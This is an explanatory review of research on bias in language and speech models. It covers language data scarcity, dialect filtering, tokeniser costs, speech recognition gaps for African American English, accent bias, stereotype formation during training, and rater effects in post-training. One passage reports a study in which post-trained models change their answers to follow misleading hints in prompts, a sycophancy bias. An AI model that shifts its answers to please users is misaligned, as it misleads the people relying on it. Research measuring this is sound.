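Comparing a model's ability across languages is difficult, because a test in Fijian and a test in German may not be equally hard. Burkert and colleagues addressed this by asking each model to translate an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, to translate it back. Three small language models compared the original sentence with the final version and scored how much of the meaning was preserved. The researchers used the same 100 English sentences for every language and based their main results on the 50 hardest. On a sample of 300 round trips, the average score from the three small models had a correlation of 0.78 with the average score from three professional linguists.

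One study tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.89 for Portuguese, 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French, but only 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. Across 29 languages, a language's score correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of its share of the web crawl.

Because the relationship is logarithmic, the score depends on how many times larger one language's share is than another's. From Fijian to German, the share rises about 60,000-fold, or nearly five tenfold steps, and the score rises by 0.59, which is roughly 0.12 per step. Moving from 0.001% to 0.01% of the web would be associated with the same gain as moving from 0.1% to 1%, but requires a hundredth as much added text. The curves for face and skin images had the same shape, with the first examples of a group helping most.

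The correlation was just as strong among the ten Indo-European languages alone (0.86) and among the other nineteen (0.84), so language family doesn't explain it. But it doesn't prove that adding pages would raise a language's score. After pre-training, companies also do more work on languages with many pages. Some languages may also be harder to translate to and from English, and a round-trip test can't separate that from a model's weakness in the language.

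Maltese is the clearest exception. It has about the same share as Kinyarwanda, 0.003%, yet scores around 0.74. Burkert and colleagues point to its status as an official language of the European Union, which brings investment and carefully translated documents. A model can learn which phrases correspond from a law in Maltese paired with the same law in English, so that text is probably worth far more than a web page of the same length, a difference that a page count doesn't capture.

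The gap between scarce and well-supported languages has narrowed. Average scores on the scarce languages rose from 0.33 for the earliest models tested to 0.51 for the latest, while scores on the best-supported languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The gap narrowed partly because the best-supported languages had little room to improve, but the gains on scarce languages are still large, and the best recent models score about 0.74 on them.

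The remaining gap depends heavily on the model. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) sends text through chains of several languages. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 out of 100 on chains of common languages and 79.4 on chains of scarce ones. The next-best model on the scarce languages, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 64.4. A language's share of the training data can't alone explain a 15-point difference between two models on the same languages, unless their developers used very different data, which nobody outside the companies can check.

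A model's score can also improve after its training ends. In all 27 comparisons that Burkert and colleagues made, a model translated better when it worked through the problem in writing before answering, and the average gain in score was 0.05.

### What carries over from one language to another

Fijian makes up only about one page in a million, yet models can translate it. Much of this ability comes from training on other languages, an effect researchers call cross-lingual transfer. A network trained on many languages at once tends to represent sentences with the same meaning as similar lists of numbers, whatever the language, because it can then reuse the same calculations. Suppose thousands of English pages in a model's training data mention that aspirin thins the blood, but no Kazakh pages do. If the data includes enough Kazakh for the model to connect the Kazakh words for "aspirin" and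 "blood" with the English ones, the model can still answer a question in Kazakh about aspirin's effect on blood.

The formula of Rolf and colleagues has one term that shrinks as the total amount of training data grows and another that shrinks only as the language's own data grows. Transfer from other languages belongs to the first term. A model can learn what a Kazakh word means only from Kazakh text or translations, and the same is true of anything that people have written about only in Kazakh.

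English text also often can't teach a model another language's grammar. Fijian has one verb form for eating (*kana*) and another for eating something (*kania*). English uses "eat" for both, so a model can't learn the difference from English text. Linguists working with Burkert and colleagues used the wrong form in a Fijian sentence about eating fish, and three of five models accepted it.

The benchmark includes 100 sentences like this for each language, half of them correct. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36. This score understates how well the models judge grammar in general, because the linguists were paid for sentences that fooled at least two of the five models. On sentences not chosen to fool models, scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. The grammar scores also can't be used to rank languages, since each language has its own sentences.

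*Left Behind* (2026) used 2,000 answers from language models to measure how much worse they perform in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The models scored 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower when questions were in Kazakh or Mongolian. Encouraging transfer from English helped some models but did little for those that already reasoned through English internally. This fits the idea that those models had already gained most of what they could from English, and that the rest of the gap came from too little training data in Kazakh and Mongolian.

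The worst performer, the only model designed for wide language coverage, answered in a related but wrong language. Transfer between languages may itself be the cause, since a model trained on little text in one language can switch to a related language with more training data, but the study did not test this.

### What filters remove

Before training a model on web text, developers filter out spam, duplicates and offensive text. These filters can remove some people's writing more often than others'. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined this in C4, a cleaned collection of English web text used to train many language models. C4's creators had deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms.

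The researchers compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They couldn't know who wrote each page, so they used a classifier that sorts text by dialect.

| Most likely dialect of the document | Removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

After filtering, 97.8% of the documents were in White-aligned English, 0.09% in Hispanic-aligned English and 0.07% in African American English. Calculating back from these figures gives African American English a share of about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied. The filter therefore reduced the dialect's share considerably, but most of the scarcity existed before filtering.

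The percentages depend on the classifier, which was trained on 60 million tweets and census data on the places they came from. It may be less accurate on web pages, which differ from tweets. Because so few documents are in African American English, even rare mistakes could distort the result. If the classifier mislabelled one White-aligned page in 2,000, those pages would make up most of the 0.07%. It could also have learned to treat swearing as a sign of the dialect, in which case a blocklist of swear words would inevitably remove pages it had labelled as African American English. The direction of the result is still plausible, because a blocklist filters out a word whether it is used as an insult or among friends.

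Developers now rely more on quality filters, which score each page by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good, such as encyclopaedia articles or school material. These filters need no list of forbidden words, but they can still give everyday writing in a dialect a low score because it seldom resembles an encyclopaedia. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American English in 12 open collections of mostly English text, taking samples of 250 gigabytes from the four largest. According to the summary in Mojarad and Tang (2026), *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, the dialect made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents, and common quality filters removed it more often than mainstream American English.

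More crawling won't correct this as long as the same filters process the new pages, but developers can change a filter without collecting anything.

### Why scarce languages cost more tokens

Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into units called tokens. Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by counting which units occur together in a large sample of text. A common procedure starts with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring units that occur together most often, until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers have chosen. Words that are frequent in the sample end up as single tokens, while rare words remain split into several tokens.

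Burkert and colleagues illustrate their grammar test with a faulty Khmer sentence. In its corrected form, it means "I bought two sets of clothes":

ខ្ញុំទិញខោអាវពីរឈុត។

The English sentence has 29 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, and the standard encoding stores each in one byte. The Khmer sentence has 20 characters, but each takes three bytes. The table shows how an idealised tokeniser would process the two sentences.

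| | English | Khmer |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 29 | 20 |
| Bytes | 29 | 60 |
| Tokens if the sample had plenty of the language | 7 | 6 |
| Tokens if the sample had none of it | 29 | 60 |

If the sample contained plenty of Khmer, the tokeniser would learn all five words and the full stop, and the sentence would take slightly fewer tokens than in English. It would take ten times as many if the sample contained no Khmer.

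Real tokenisers cover most of this range. Burkert and colleagues counted how many tokens each company's tokeniser uses per character, relative to English. Google's uses 2.2 times as many for Khmer, which would make the example about 11 tokens long. Mistral's and NVIDIA's use 10 to 13 times as many for languages such as Khmer and Tigrinya. The upper end is close to one token per byte, as if the tokeniser had learned no Khmer. For other European languages the factor is about 1.1. Counting per character exaggerates the difference between scripts, since a Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter, but this doesn't affect comparisons between tokenisers on the same Khmer text.

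Companies charge by the token, so the same Khmer text can cost about six times as much with one provider as with another. A model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once, so it can take in less Khmer than English. This measurement doesn't show whether splitting words into fragments also makes models worse at a language. It could, because the model has to learn to put a word together before it can learn what the word means, and it has few examples to learn from.

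The skew in the tokens comes from both data and design. The jump from 6 tokens to 60 in the example comes from the sample, and English would also need more tokens if the sample left it out. But if the sample left out both languages, the Khmer in the example would still take twice as many tokens as the English, because the encoding uses three bytes for each Khmer character. Developers also choose the vocabulary size and which text to count. They can give Khmer more weight in the sample than it has on the web, or enlarge the vocabulary to fit Khmer words without pushing out English ones, though that makes the model bigger. The difference between Google and Mistral shows that a company doesn't have to accept the web's proportions, but it doesn't show which of these choices caused the difference.

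### Five speech recognisers and African American English

In speech, a dialect can be scarce in recordings as well as in text. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black speakers in the eastern United States and 42 White speakers in California. They cut the interviews into clips and chose 2,141 from each group, matched by the speaker's age and sex and the length of the clip. Their measure compares the software's transcript with a human one:

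word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the human transcript

The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers. Microsoft had the lowest rates (0.27 and 0.15) and Apple the highest (0.45 and 0.23). Black men had the highest average rate of any group, at 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women. The averages understate the practical difference. If a transcript with an error rate above 0.5 is useless, 23% of the clips of Black speakers produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the clips of White speakers.

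Speech recognisers of that time generally had two parts: an acoustic model, which matched sounds to possible words, and a language model, which estimated how likely each sequence of words was. Koenecke and colleagues tried to find out which part was responsible.

They first checked whether the software's vocabulary was missing more of the words that Black speakers used, and it wasn't. The vocabulary of Google's recogniser, for example, included at least 98.7% of the words that Black speakers used and 98.6% of those that White speakers used.

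Next came word order. The companies' language models were secret, so the researchers used public ones such as GPT-2 and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that a model considers plausible at each point:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each word, given the words before it)

Perplexity measures how hard text is for a model to predict. A model that gives every next word a probability of 1 in 50 has a perplexity of 50. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the White speakers', partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words. Some constructions were harder to predict, however. African American English allows speakers to leave out "is" or "are", and "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". But such phrases were not common enough to make the Black speakers' words harder to predict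 overall.

The researchers found 206 cases in which a Black and a White speaker of the same sex and similar age said exactly the same five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the".

| Recogniser | Error rate, Black speakers | Error rate, White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 |

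A language model scores identical words the same way whoever says them, so any difference in transcription accuracy must come from the sound. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models were at fault, probably because they were trained on too little audio from Black speakers.

The first conclusion is much better supported than the second, since the researchers had no access to the training data and did not retrain any models. Recordings can also differ even when the words are the same. The interviews from Princeville, North Carolina, where the median error rate was highest (0.38), were on cassette tape. The researchers doubted that the tape mattered much, and they had better evidence that the dialect did. A linguist counted dialect features in 150 clips, and clips with more of them had more errors. Speakers from Rochester, New York, used few of these features, and their median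 error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.18 and 0.15 at the two Californian sites.

### Newer recognisers and more speech data

A phrase that a Black and a White speaker both used is unlikely to contain grammar that only one of them uses, so the test of identical phrases couldn't measure how such grammar affects speech recognition. Mojarad and Tang measured this effect with five recognition models on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. They compared a feature of pronunciation, dropping the last consonant of a word like "test", with a feature of grammar, leaving out "is" or "are".

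The grammatical feature caused more errors across the transcript as a whole. The missing consonant mostly caused an error in that one word, and it significantly raised the overall error rate in only one of the five models. When both features occurred together, their effects added rather than multiplied, although the study could have missed a moderate interaction. These findings mean that recordings of people reading standard sentences in an African American accent would not be enough. They don't overturn the earlier result, which concerned the whole gap between Black and White speakers and many more features of pronunciation.

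Bigger models have not solved the problem. In the two model families where Mojarad and Tang could compare versions, the larger or better-trained ones made fewer mistakes overall, but the extra errors from the two features did not consistently decrease. In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 prominent speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of English accents. The gap between mainstream American English and minority accents did not reliably narrow over time. For some accents, the word error rate even rose sharply from one generation of a system to the next, by as much as 65 percentage points, while mainstream American English saw no such increase. A developer who tests mainly on mainstream speech would miss these increases. *Gender Shades* found the same evaluation bias in tests of face software.

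Adding the right recordings helps. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), from Google, describes a classifier that picks out recordings likely to be in African American English. The team used those recordings to train an existing recogniser further. Its error rate on the dialect fell by 7.7% of its earlier value, and the gap with mainstream American English shrank by 38.9%. If the error rate on mainstream English stayed the same, the rate on African American English was about 25% higher than that before the extra training and about 15% higher afterwards.

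Training on equal amounts of data from each dialect may not be enough to make a speech recogniser work equally well for all of them. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2023 study of Irish in which a recogniser trained this way still did better on some dialects than on others. They also cite work on Dutch and Mandarin in which differences in pronunciation explained only a fraction of the performance gaps between groups of speakers.

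### Models that score the speaker

Speech recognisers only transcribe what someone said, but some newer models take in speech directly and respond to it. Employers or schools could use these models to assess people. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of models from Google and OpenAI. In interviews and tests, the models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower marks than Americans and Britons, although all of them read from one script.

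As with the identical phrases, the shared script rules out differences in what people said, which leaves at least two explanations. The models may have misrecognised some words and marked the answers down for making less sense, which would be a performance gap that more accented recordings could reduce. Or they may have recognised every word and still rated the accent lower, which would be a stereotyped association. More recordings would not necessarily help with that, because a model can have such an association without audio. *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, 2025) reports that GPT-5 and Llama rate speakers of German dialects less favourably than speakers of Standard German.

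Other tests suggest that the effect of an accent varies greatly with the model and the task. *VIBE* (2026) measured how far 12 audio models' answers shift when the speaker's accent changes. With recordings of 24 non-native speakers, the shift was largest when people asked for advice (8.25 on the benchmark's scale) and smallest when the model reviewed a job candidate (1.97). The small shift in candidate reviews seems to conflict with the Washington result, though bias may show up more easily in a numerical score than in a written review. The models ranked in much the same order on a second collection of accents, so the differences between them are unlikely to be due to chance.

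*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found less accent bias. A language model compared answers that speech models had given to people with six accents, and its preferences did not differ significantly between mainstream American English and any other accent. It judged the answers equally respectful in 88% of the comparisons. One model, LFM2-Audio, gave more helpful answers to southern British speakers than to eastern European ones, by 0.59 points, while the largest difference for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14. The models were answering questions, not evaluating the speakers, so these results give little assurance that a model would score a Nigerian applicant's interview fairly.

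## When stereotypes form during the training of language models

In pre-training, developers train a language model to predict the next word in a very large general corpus. In post-training, they train it further on chosen examples and feedback so that it follows instructions and avoids offensive answers. Stereotyped associations that come from the corpus should appear during pre-training, while those that come from the people who write and rate the later examples should appear during post-training. Researchers can test this when a developer publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in its training.

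### How a stereotype benchmark works

A half-trained model often can't answer questions, so researchers compare the probabilities it gives to two sentences. A pair in the benchmark CrowS-Pairs might say that old people can't learn new tricks and that young people can't. StereoSet, a similar benchmark, usually keeps the group and changes the trait, for example by calling Italy full of lazy people or full of diligent people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model favours the stereotype:

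bias score = pairs in which the stereotyped sentence scores higher / all pairs

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used both benchmarks to track models through training. They divided the logarithm of each sentence's probability by the sentence's length in bytes, because a longer sentence nearly always has a lower probability. A score of 50% should then mean the model has no preference.

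Both benchmarks have well-known faults. In *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, crowd workers approved 80% of a sample of its pairs and 62% of a sample from StereoSet. According to *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a 2021 audit of four such datasets, including these two, found it unclear which stereotype nearly half of the items captured. CrowS-Pairs now carries a warning about its reliability, and *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) still describes considerable noise in both benchmarks. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that CrowS-Pairs covers mainly American stereotypes and that its short, isolated sentences miss bias that depends on context. Yahia and colleagues used a 2022 revision of CrowS-Pairs that corrects some of the pairs.

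A score of 50% isn't always neutral either. Before any training, OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion adjustable numbers, favoured the stereotype in 46% of all pairs but in only 21% of the pairs about religion. Its numbers were still random, so it can't have learned anything about religions. A likely cause is that the scores are divided by length. An untrained network gives every token about the same probability, so if two sentences have the same number of tokens, the one with more letters gets the better score per byte. A sentence about Christians would then tend to score better than the same sentence about Muslims or Jews.

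By the end of pre-training, the religion score had risen to 43%. Taken at face value, this means the model still slightly preferred the sentences that go against the stereotype, even though training had moved it a long way towards the stereotypes. Changes in a score during training are therefore more informative than its distance from 50%.

### The first few per cent of pre-training

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints from several families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. The table covers OLMo 2 1B through pre-training, the shorter mid-training stage, and post-training. The language score is 1 divided by the model's perplexity when predicting the last word of a passage, so a perfect model would score 1.

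| Point in training | Share of pre-training completed | CrowS-Pairs bias score | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 46.1% | 0.000 |
| Step 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% | 0.073 |
| Step 40,000 | 2.1% | 58.4% | 0.129 |
| Step 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% | 0.151 |
| End of pre-training | 100% | 59.7% | 0.210 |
| End of mid-training | – | 59.8% | 0.185 |
| End of post-training | – | 59.7% | 0.161 |

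Yahia and colleagues place the sharpest rise in bias in the first 6.82% of pre-training, and their figures suggest that about 90% of the total rise came in the first 2%. After that, the changes were mostly smaller than the margin of error, about 2.4 points either way. Bias also appeared early in the larger OLMo 2 models and in Pythia, another open model family.

The bias score and the language score rose together during pre-training, with a correlation of about 0.9. This is weak evidence of a connection, because any two scores that rise quickly at first and slowly later will correlate. The language score kept rising after the bias score had levelled off, so later gains in language skill came with little additional stereotyping.

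The total score stayed flat after pre-training, but the scores for some categories rose while others fell. Between the end of mid-training and the end of post-training, the score for race fell from 60.0% to 56.3%, while the score for nationality rose from 53.2% to 57.9%. The score for sexual orientation fell from 48.4% to 40.9%, but that is a change in only seven of 93 pairs.

### Word pairs in the corpus

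Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes form early because they are frequent word patterns, which a model has to learn in order to predict text at all. If so, the model should favour a stereotype most strongly where the corpus does. They measured the corpus with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

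PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u and v together) / ( P(u) × P(v) ) ]

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 passages, with "Italy" in 100 of them, "lazy" in 200 and "diligent" in 100. By chance, "Italy" would appear with "lazy" in two passages and with "diligent" in one.

| Word pair | Shared passages expected by chance | Actual shared passages | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, lazy | 2 | 8 | log₂ 4 = 2 |
| Italy, diligent | 1 | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 |

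"Italy" appears with "lazy" four times as often as with "diligent", partly because "lazy" is twice as common in the corpus. PMI corrects for this difference in word frequency. The PMI of "Italy" is still 1 higher with "lazy" than with "diligent", which means its association with "lazy" is twice as strong.

The researchers calculated this difference for every benchmark item by counting words that appeared within 40 words of each other in large samples of the models' own training text. They then checked whether the model tended to favour the stereotype on items with a larger difference, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained networks showed no such relationship, but it was significant from step 2,000 onwards in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both benchmarks. In OLMo 2, it stayed fairly steady through post-training. Co-occurrence in captions similarly predicted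 the gender bias of models trained on LAION-400M.

This is better evidence than two curves that rise together, because it predicts which stereotypes a model will favour, but it is still a correlation. A model trained on a different web corpus might match these counts nearly as well if web corpora share the same stereotypes.

### Twenty-five mixtures of text

Changing the corpus is a more direct test. Yahia and colleagues examined 25 models from the DataDecide collection that have the same architecture, size and amount of training but were trained on different mixtures of text. Some mixtures leave out a source such as Reddit, some combine two corpora in different proportions, and others keep only the pages a quality filter ranks highest.

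The models had broadly similar bias profiles. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.00% to 59.75%, and most models scored high for disability and low for religion and sexual orientation. All 25 mixtures consist largely of English web text, so they probably contain much the same stereotypes. Because the experiment never removed those stereotypes, it couldn't measure their effect, and the similar profiles don't show that the choice of data hardly matters. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues removed associations from the training data of their picture–text models, the models' bias fell.

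Part of the common profile may also come from the benchmark, since religion and sexual orientation had the lowest scores even in the untrained OLMo 2 1B.

Filtering for educational pages did make a noticeable difference in one group of mixtures. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline, a collection of web pages already filtered for quality, scored 59.15%. When an additional filter that favours educational pages kept only the top 3% of that collection, the score was 52.00%. If these models started near 46%, as OLMo 2 1B did, the additional filter prevented about half of the rise. Two looser versions of the filter gave 54.86% and 55.40%, but a third gave 58.62%. Deas and colleagues found that common quality filters remove African American English more often than mainstream American English, so strict filtering could reduce stereotypes about a group while also leaving less of the group's own writing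 in the training data.

Other changes had no consistent effect. Keeping the top 10% of pages ranked by a different filter raised the score by 3.70 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 on another. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

### Ten runs on the same data

Some of the differences between mixtures could be due to chance, because each model came from a single training run. A random seed is a number that determines the network's starting values and the order of its training examples. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models, each with 410 million adjustable numbers, that differed only in their seeds. The table compares the standard deviation of these models' final CrowS-Pairs scores with that of the 25 mixtures, in percentage points.

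| Type of stereotype | Number of pairs | Spread between 10 seeds | Spread between 25 mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 72 | 5.91 | 3.93 |
| Disability | 65 | 3.91 | 3.08 |
| Age | 91 | 3.85 | 5.24 |
| Race | 508 | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| Gender | 320 | 1.31 | 2.76 |
| All pairs | 1,677 | 1.21 | 1.77 |

Scores for physical appearance ranged from 45.83% to 65.28% across seeds, a spread of 19.44 points, while the overall score varied by only 3.94 points. Changing only the seed, with the same data and architecture, could therefore turn a model that seemed to lean slightly against stereotypes about appearance into one that clearly favoured them.

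Chance alone would produce about the same 19-point range, because the benchmark has only 72 pairs about appearance. If you toss 72 coins and count the heads, and do this ten times, the highest and lowest percentages of heads will typically differ by about 18 points. With 1,677 coins, they will differ by just under 4. The scores varied between seeds by almost exactly these amounts, so the result doesn't show that bias about appearance is especially unstable, only that one run and a few dozen sentences aren't enough to judge a model or a dataset.

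The comparison with the mixtures is rough because those models were larger and trained on different text. The spread between mixtures is still clearly wider than the spread between seeds for gender, but not for race or appearance. The seven-point drop after educational filtering is much larger than the change that a different seed usually produced.

Developers also can't solve the problem by picking a good seed. The seed closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and the seeds' ranking changed during training.

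### Inside the model before and after post-training

A score can stay the same while the calculation behind it changes. To check for this, Yahia and colleagues used a method called activation patching on three small models, OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They ran a sentence such as the one about Italy and recorded the numbers that the model computed at each layer. Next they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Italy", which weakened the preference for "lazy" over "diligent". Finally they put the original numbers back at one layer and measured how much of the lost preference returned:

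recovery = (preference after restoring − preference with noise) / (original preference − preference with noise)

A recovery of 1 means that those numbers fully restored the preference. The layers with high recovery were nearly the same before and after post-training. Moving the numbers from the model before post-training into the model after it, or the reverse, changed recovery at the first layer by at most 0.024. Post-training evidently left the internal representation of these stereotypes largely intact.

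The strength of the preferences did change a little. Stereotypes about professions grew 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 10% stronger in Qwen2.5. In Llama 3.2 they became 9% weaker, although that could be chance.

The same experiment exposes another weakness of StereoSet. In OLMo 2, adding noise to the word for the person or group removed only about 40% of the preference on the gender items. The noise may not have erased the word completely, but some of the remaining 60% probably has nothing to do with gender, because one of the two traits is a more common word or fits the sentence better.

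### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used experiments to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They studied cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. An example is the framing effect, where a treatment with a 90% survival rate seems better than one with a 10% death rate. For each of 32 biases, they compared a model's answers to a neutral question and to a version designed to trigger the bias. The resulting scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic effect.

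Researchers started with two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two collections of instructions with answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each model further on each collection three times, using different random seeds, which gave 12 models. Models trained on the same collection should have similar biases if the biases came from the instructions, while models that shared a starting point should have similar biases if they came from pre-training.

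Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, is the clearest example. The table shows the average score over three seeds on one version of the test.

| Pre-trained model | Further training on Tulu-2 | Further training on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Swapping the pre-trained model reversed the sign of the bias scores, while swapping the instructions hardly changed them. The researchers also measured how clearly the models formed groups across all the biases, on a scale from −1 to 1. The result was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pre-trained model, 0.028 by instructions and 0.014 at random. Six models that other people had built from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. Pre-training therefore mattered more than the instructions, but 0.104 is low, so even models with the same starting point differed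 a great deal. In one of the four set-ups, the score for the endowment effect (overvaluing what one already owns) was 0.34 with one random seed and −0.51 with another.

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pre-training data, so a difference between them may not come from the text they learned from. The experiment may also understate the influence of the later training. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small set of added numbers and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their versions of T5 regained more than 85% of the original's improvement on a test of knowledge, but the original, with full training on Flan, had a belief bias of 0.50, five times theirs. Neither pre-trained model showed a significant belief bias before the further training, so that training was needed for the bias to appear.

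The result also does not transfer directly to social stereotypes. One of the 32 tests measured stereotyping, but its average scores were close to zero in all four set-ups, so there was almost nothing to trace.

### Models with heavier post-training

Post-training barely changed the small models' networks, so it's not surprising that the stereotypes survived. Yahia and colleagues compared each model's tables of adjustable numbers before and after post-training, using a measure on which 1 means identical apart from overall scale. The median was 0.995 for OLMo 2 1B, 0.987 for Llama 3.2 and above 0.999 for Qwen2.5. The strongest models of 2026 are far larger and go through much more post-training, which could change them more. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on models whose developers keep the checkpoints private.

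A newer open model, Olmo 3 7B, adds only a little evidence. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) located the units that contribute most to the model's biased answers. The distribution of these units across layers hardly changed over eight post-training checkpoints. The paper infers that the model learned its bias mostly in pre-training, but it included no checkpoints from that stage. Bias could also weaken without moving to other layers.

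Post-training can hide a bias without removing it. Companies train models not to produce offensive answers, so models rarely give a prejudiced reply to a direct question about a group. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an indirect test, based on one psychologists use on people, that measures how strongly a model associates two groups with two sets of attributes. Safety-trained models still showed the expected stereotypes on 15 topics. Some of this implicit bias decreased when models reasoned in writing before answering.

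*Aligned but Blind* (2025) argues that safety training can increase implicit bias because it weakens a model's internal representation of race. A model can't apply a rule against racial stereotypes if it doesn't recognize that race is involved. When the researchers strengthened the associations with race in Llama 3 8B Instruct, implicit bias fell, and the share of biased answers to direct questions dropped from 61.1% to as little as 0.5%. But the strongest version of this change made the model worse at following instructions, and the model sometimes made a positive remark instead of answering, so part of the improvement may not be real.

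Post-training can also create biases that were nearly absent before. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether a misleading hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, makes a model change its answer. Four of five pre-trained models did so at most 4% as often as their post-trained versions. This kind of bias doesn't involve social groups, but it shows that not all biases come from the corpus alone. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that instruction training can shift models in different directions. Afterward, Llama and Qwen gave more weight to a person's own preferences, while DeepSeek and Mistral gave more weight to cultural norms.

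### The people who rate answers

Post-training usually relies on people who write example answers or choose the better of two. If most of them share an outlook, the model may learn it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated this with American survey data in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They chose questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. From these they built 11 training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then trained three open models on each set, using several standard post-training methods.

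The measure was the share of a model's answers that matched one group, out of all its answers that matched either group. All three models amplified the majority's opinions on questions covered in training. On other questions, they leaned the same way, but less strongly.

As in the nurse example, a model that always picks the most likely answer will exaggerate a majority. That can't fully explain the amplification here, which remained when Liu and colleagues used the probabilities of all the answers instead of only the top one. The training method mattered more than the model. Amplification was strong when the model copied example answers, or when the last training stage taught it to prefer one answer over another. It was weakest when the last stage rewarded the better of several answers the model had produced itself. Letting the model reason before it answered removed most of the amplification,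 but its answers still followed the mixture in the data.

Further training on balanced data did not always remove a political lean from Llama 3.1 8B. A second round of training the model to copy answers from a roughly balanced set removed the lean, however strong it was. But training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers left the lean almost unchanged unless the new set clearly favoured the other side. A company whose first group of raters leaned one way might therefore need more than a balanced second group to correct the model's lean.

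These experiments used the majority answers of survey groups in place of real raters, who disagree among themselves and mostly judge things other than politics. The experiments show how an unrepresentative group of raters could affect a model, but not how any company's raters have affected one.

Stereotypes changed much less than opinions. When the models answered directly, the CrowS-Pairs score, averaged over all the training sets, fell from 67.5% to 63.5% in Llama, from 52.7% to 50.8% in Qwen and from 68.6% to 65.9% in OLMo 2 7B. On a different test, with questions that can't be answered from the given facts, the tendency to choose the stereotyped person rose in Llama, fell in Qwen and stayed the same in OLMo 2.

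A model can also become biased without training on explicit opinions. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones. Liu and colleagues did this with larger models that had learned to favour one group. The training tasks contained no explicit opinion questions, but the small models still picked up the same preferences.

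## The dispute over data and model design as the main cause

On 20 June 2020 a Twitter user gave PULSE, a program that sharpens blurred faces, a pixelated but easily recognisable picture of Barack Obama, and it returned a picture of a white man. According to VentureBeat, PULSE also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair. The Gradient published a tweet-by-tweet account of the argument that followed, which researchers have since cited in disputes about whether data is the main cause of bias.

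Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He explained that the network behind PULSE had learned from mostly white faces, and predicted that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team and had co-written *Gender Shades*, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She pointed LeCun to a tutorial and soon left the discussion.

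LeCun answered that he had been talking about this one system. He listed the data, the features (the measurements a model works with), the architecture, the objective and the way people use the system as causes of social bias in machine learning. But he thought data was the primary cause in modern systems. Developers used to design features by hand and could build their own assumptions into them. Now general-purpose networks learn their features from raw pixels. He argued that choosing one type of network over another would not bias a system towards certain kinds of people.

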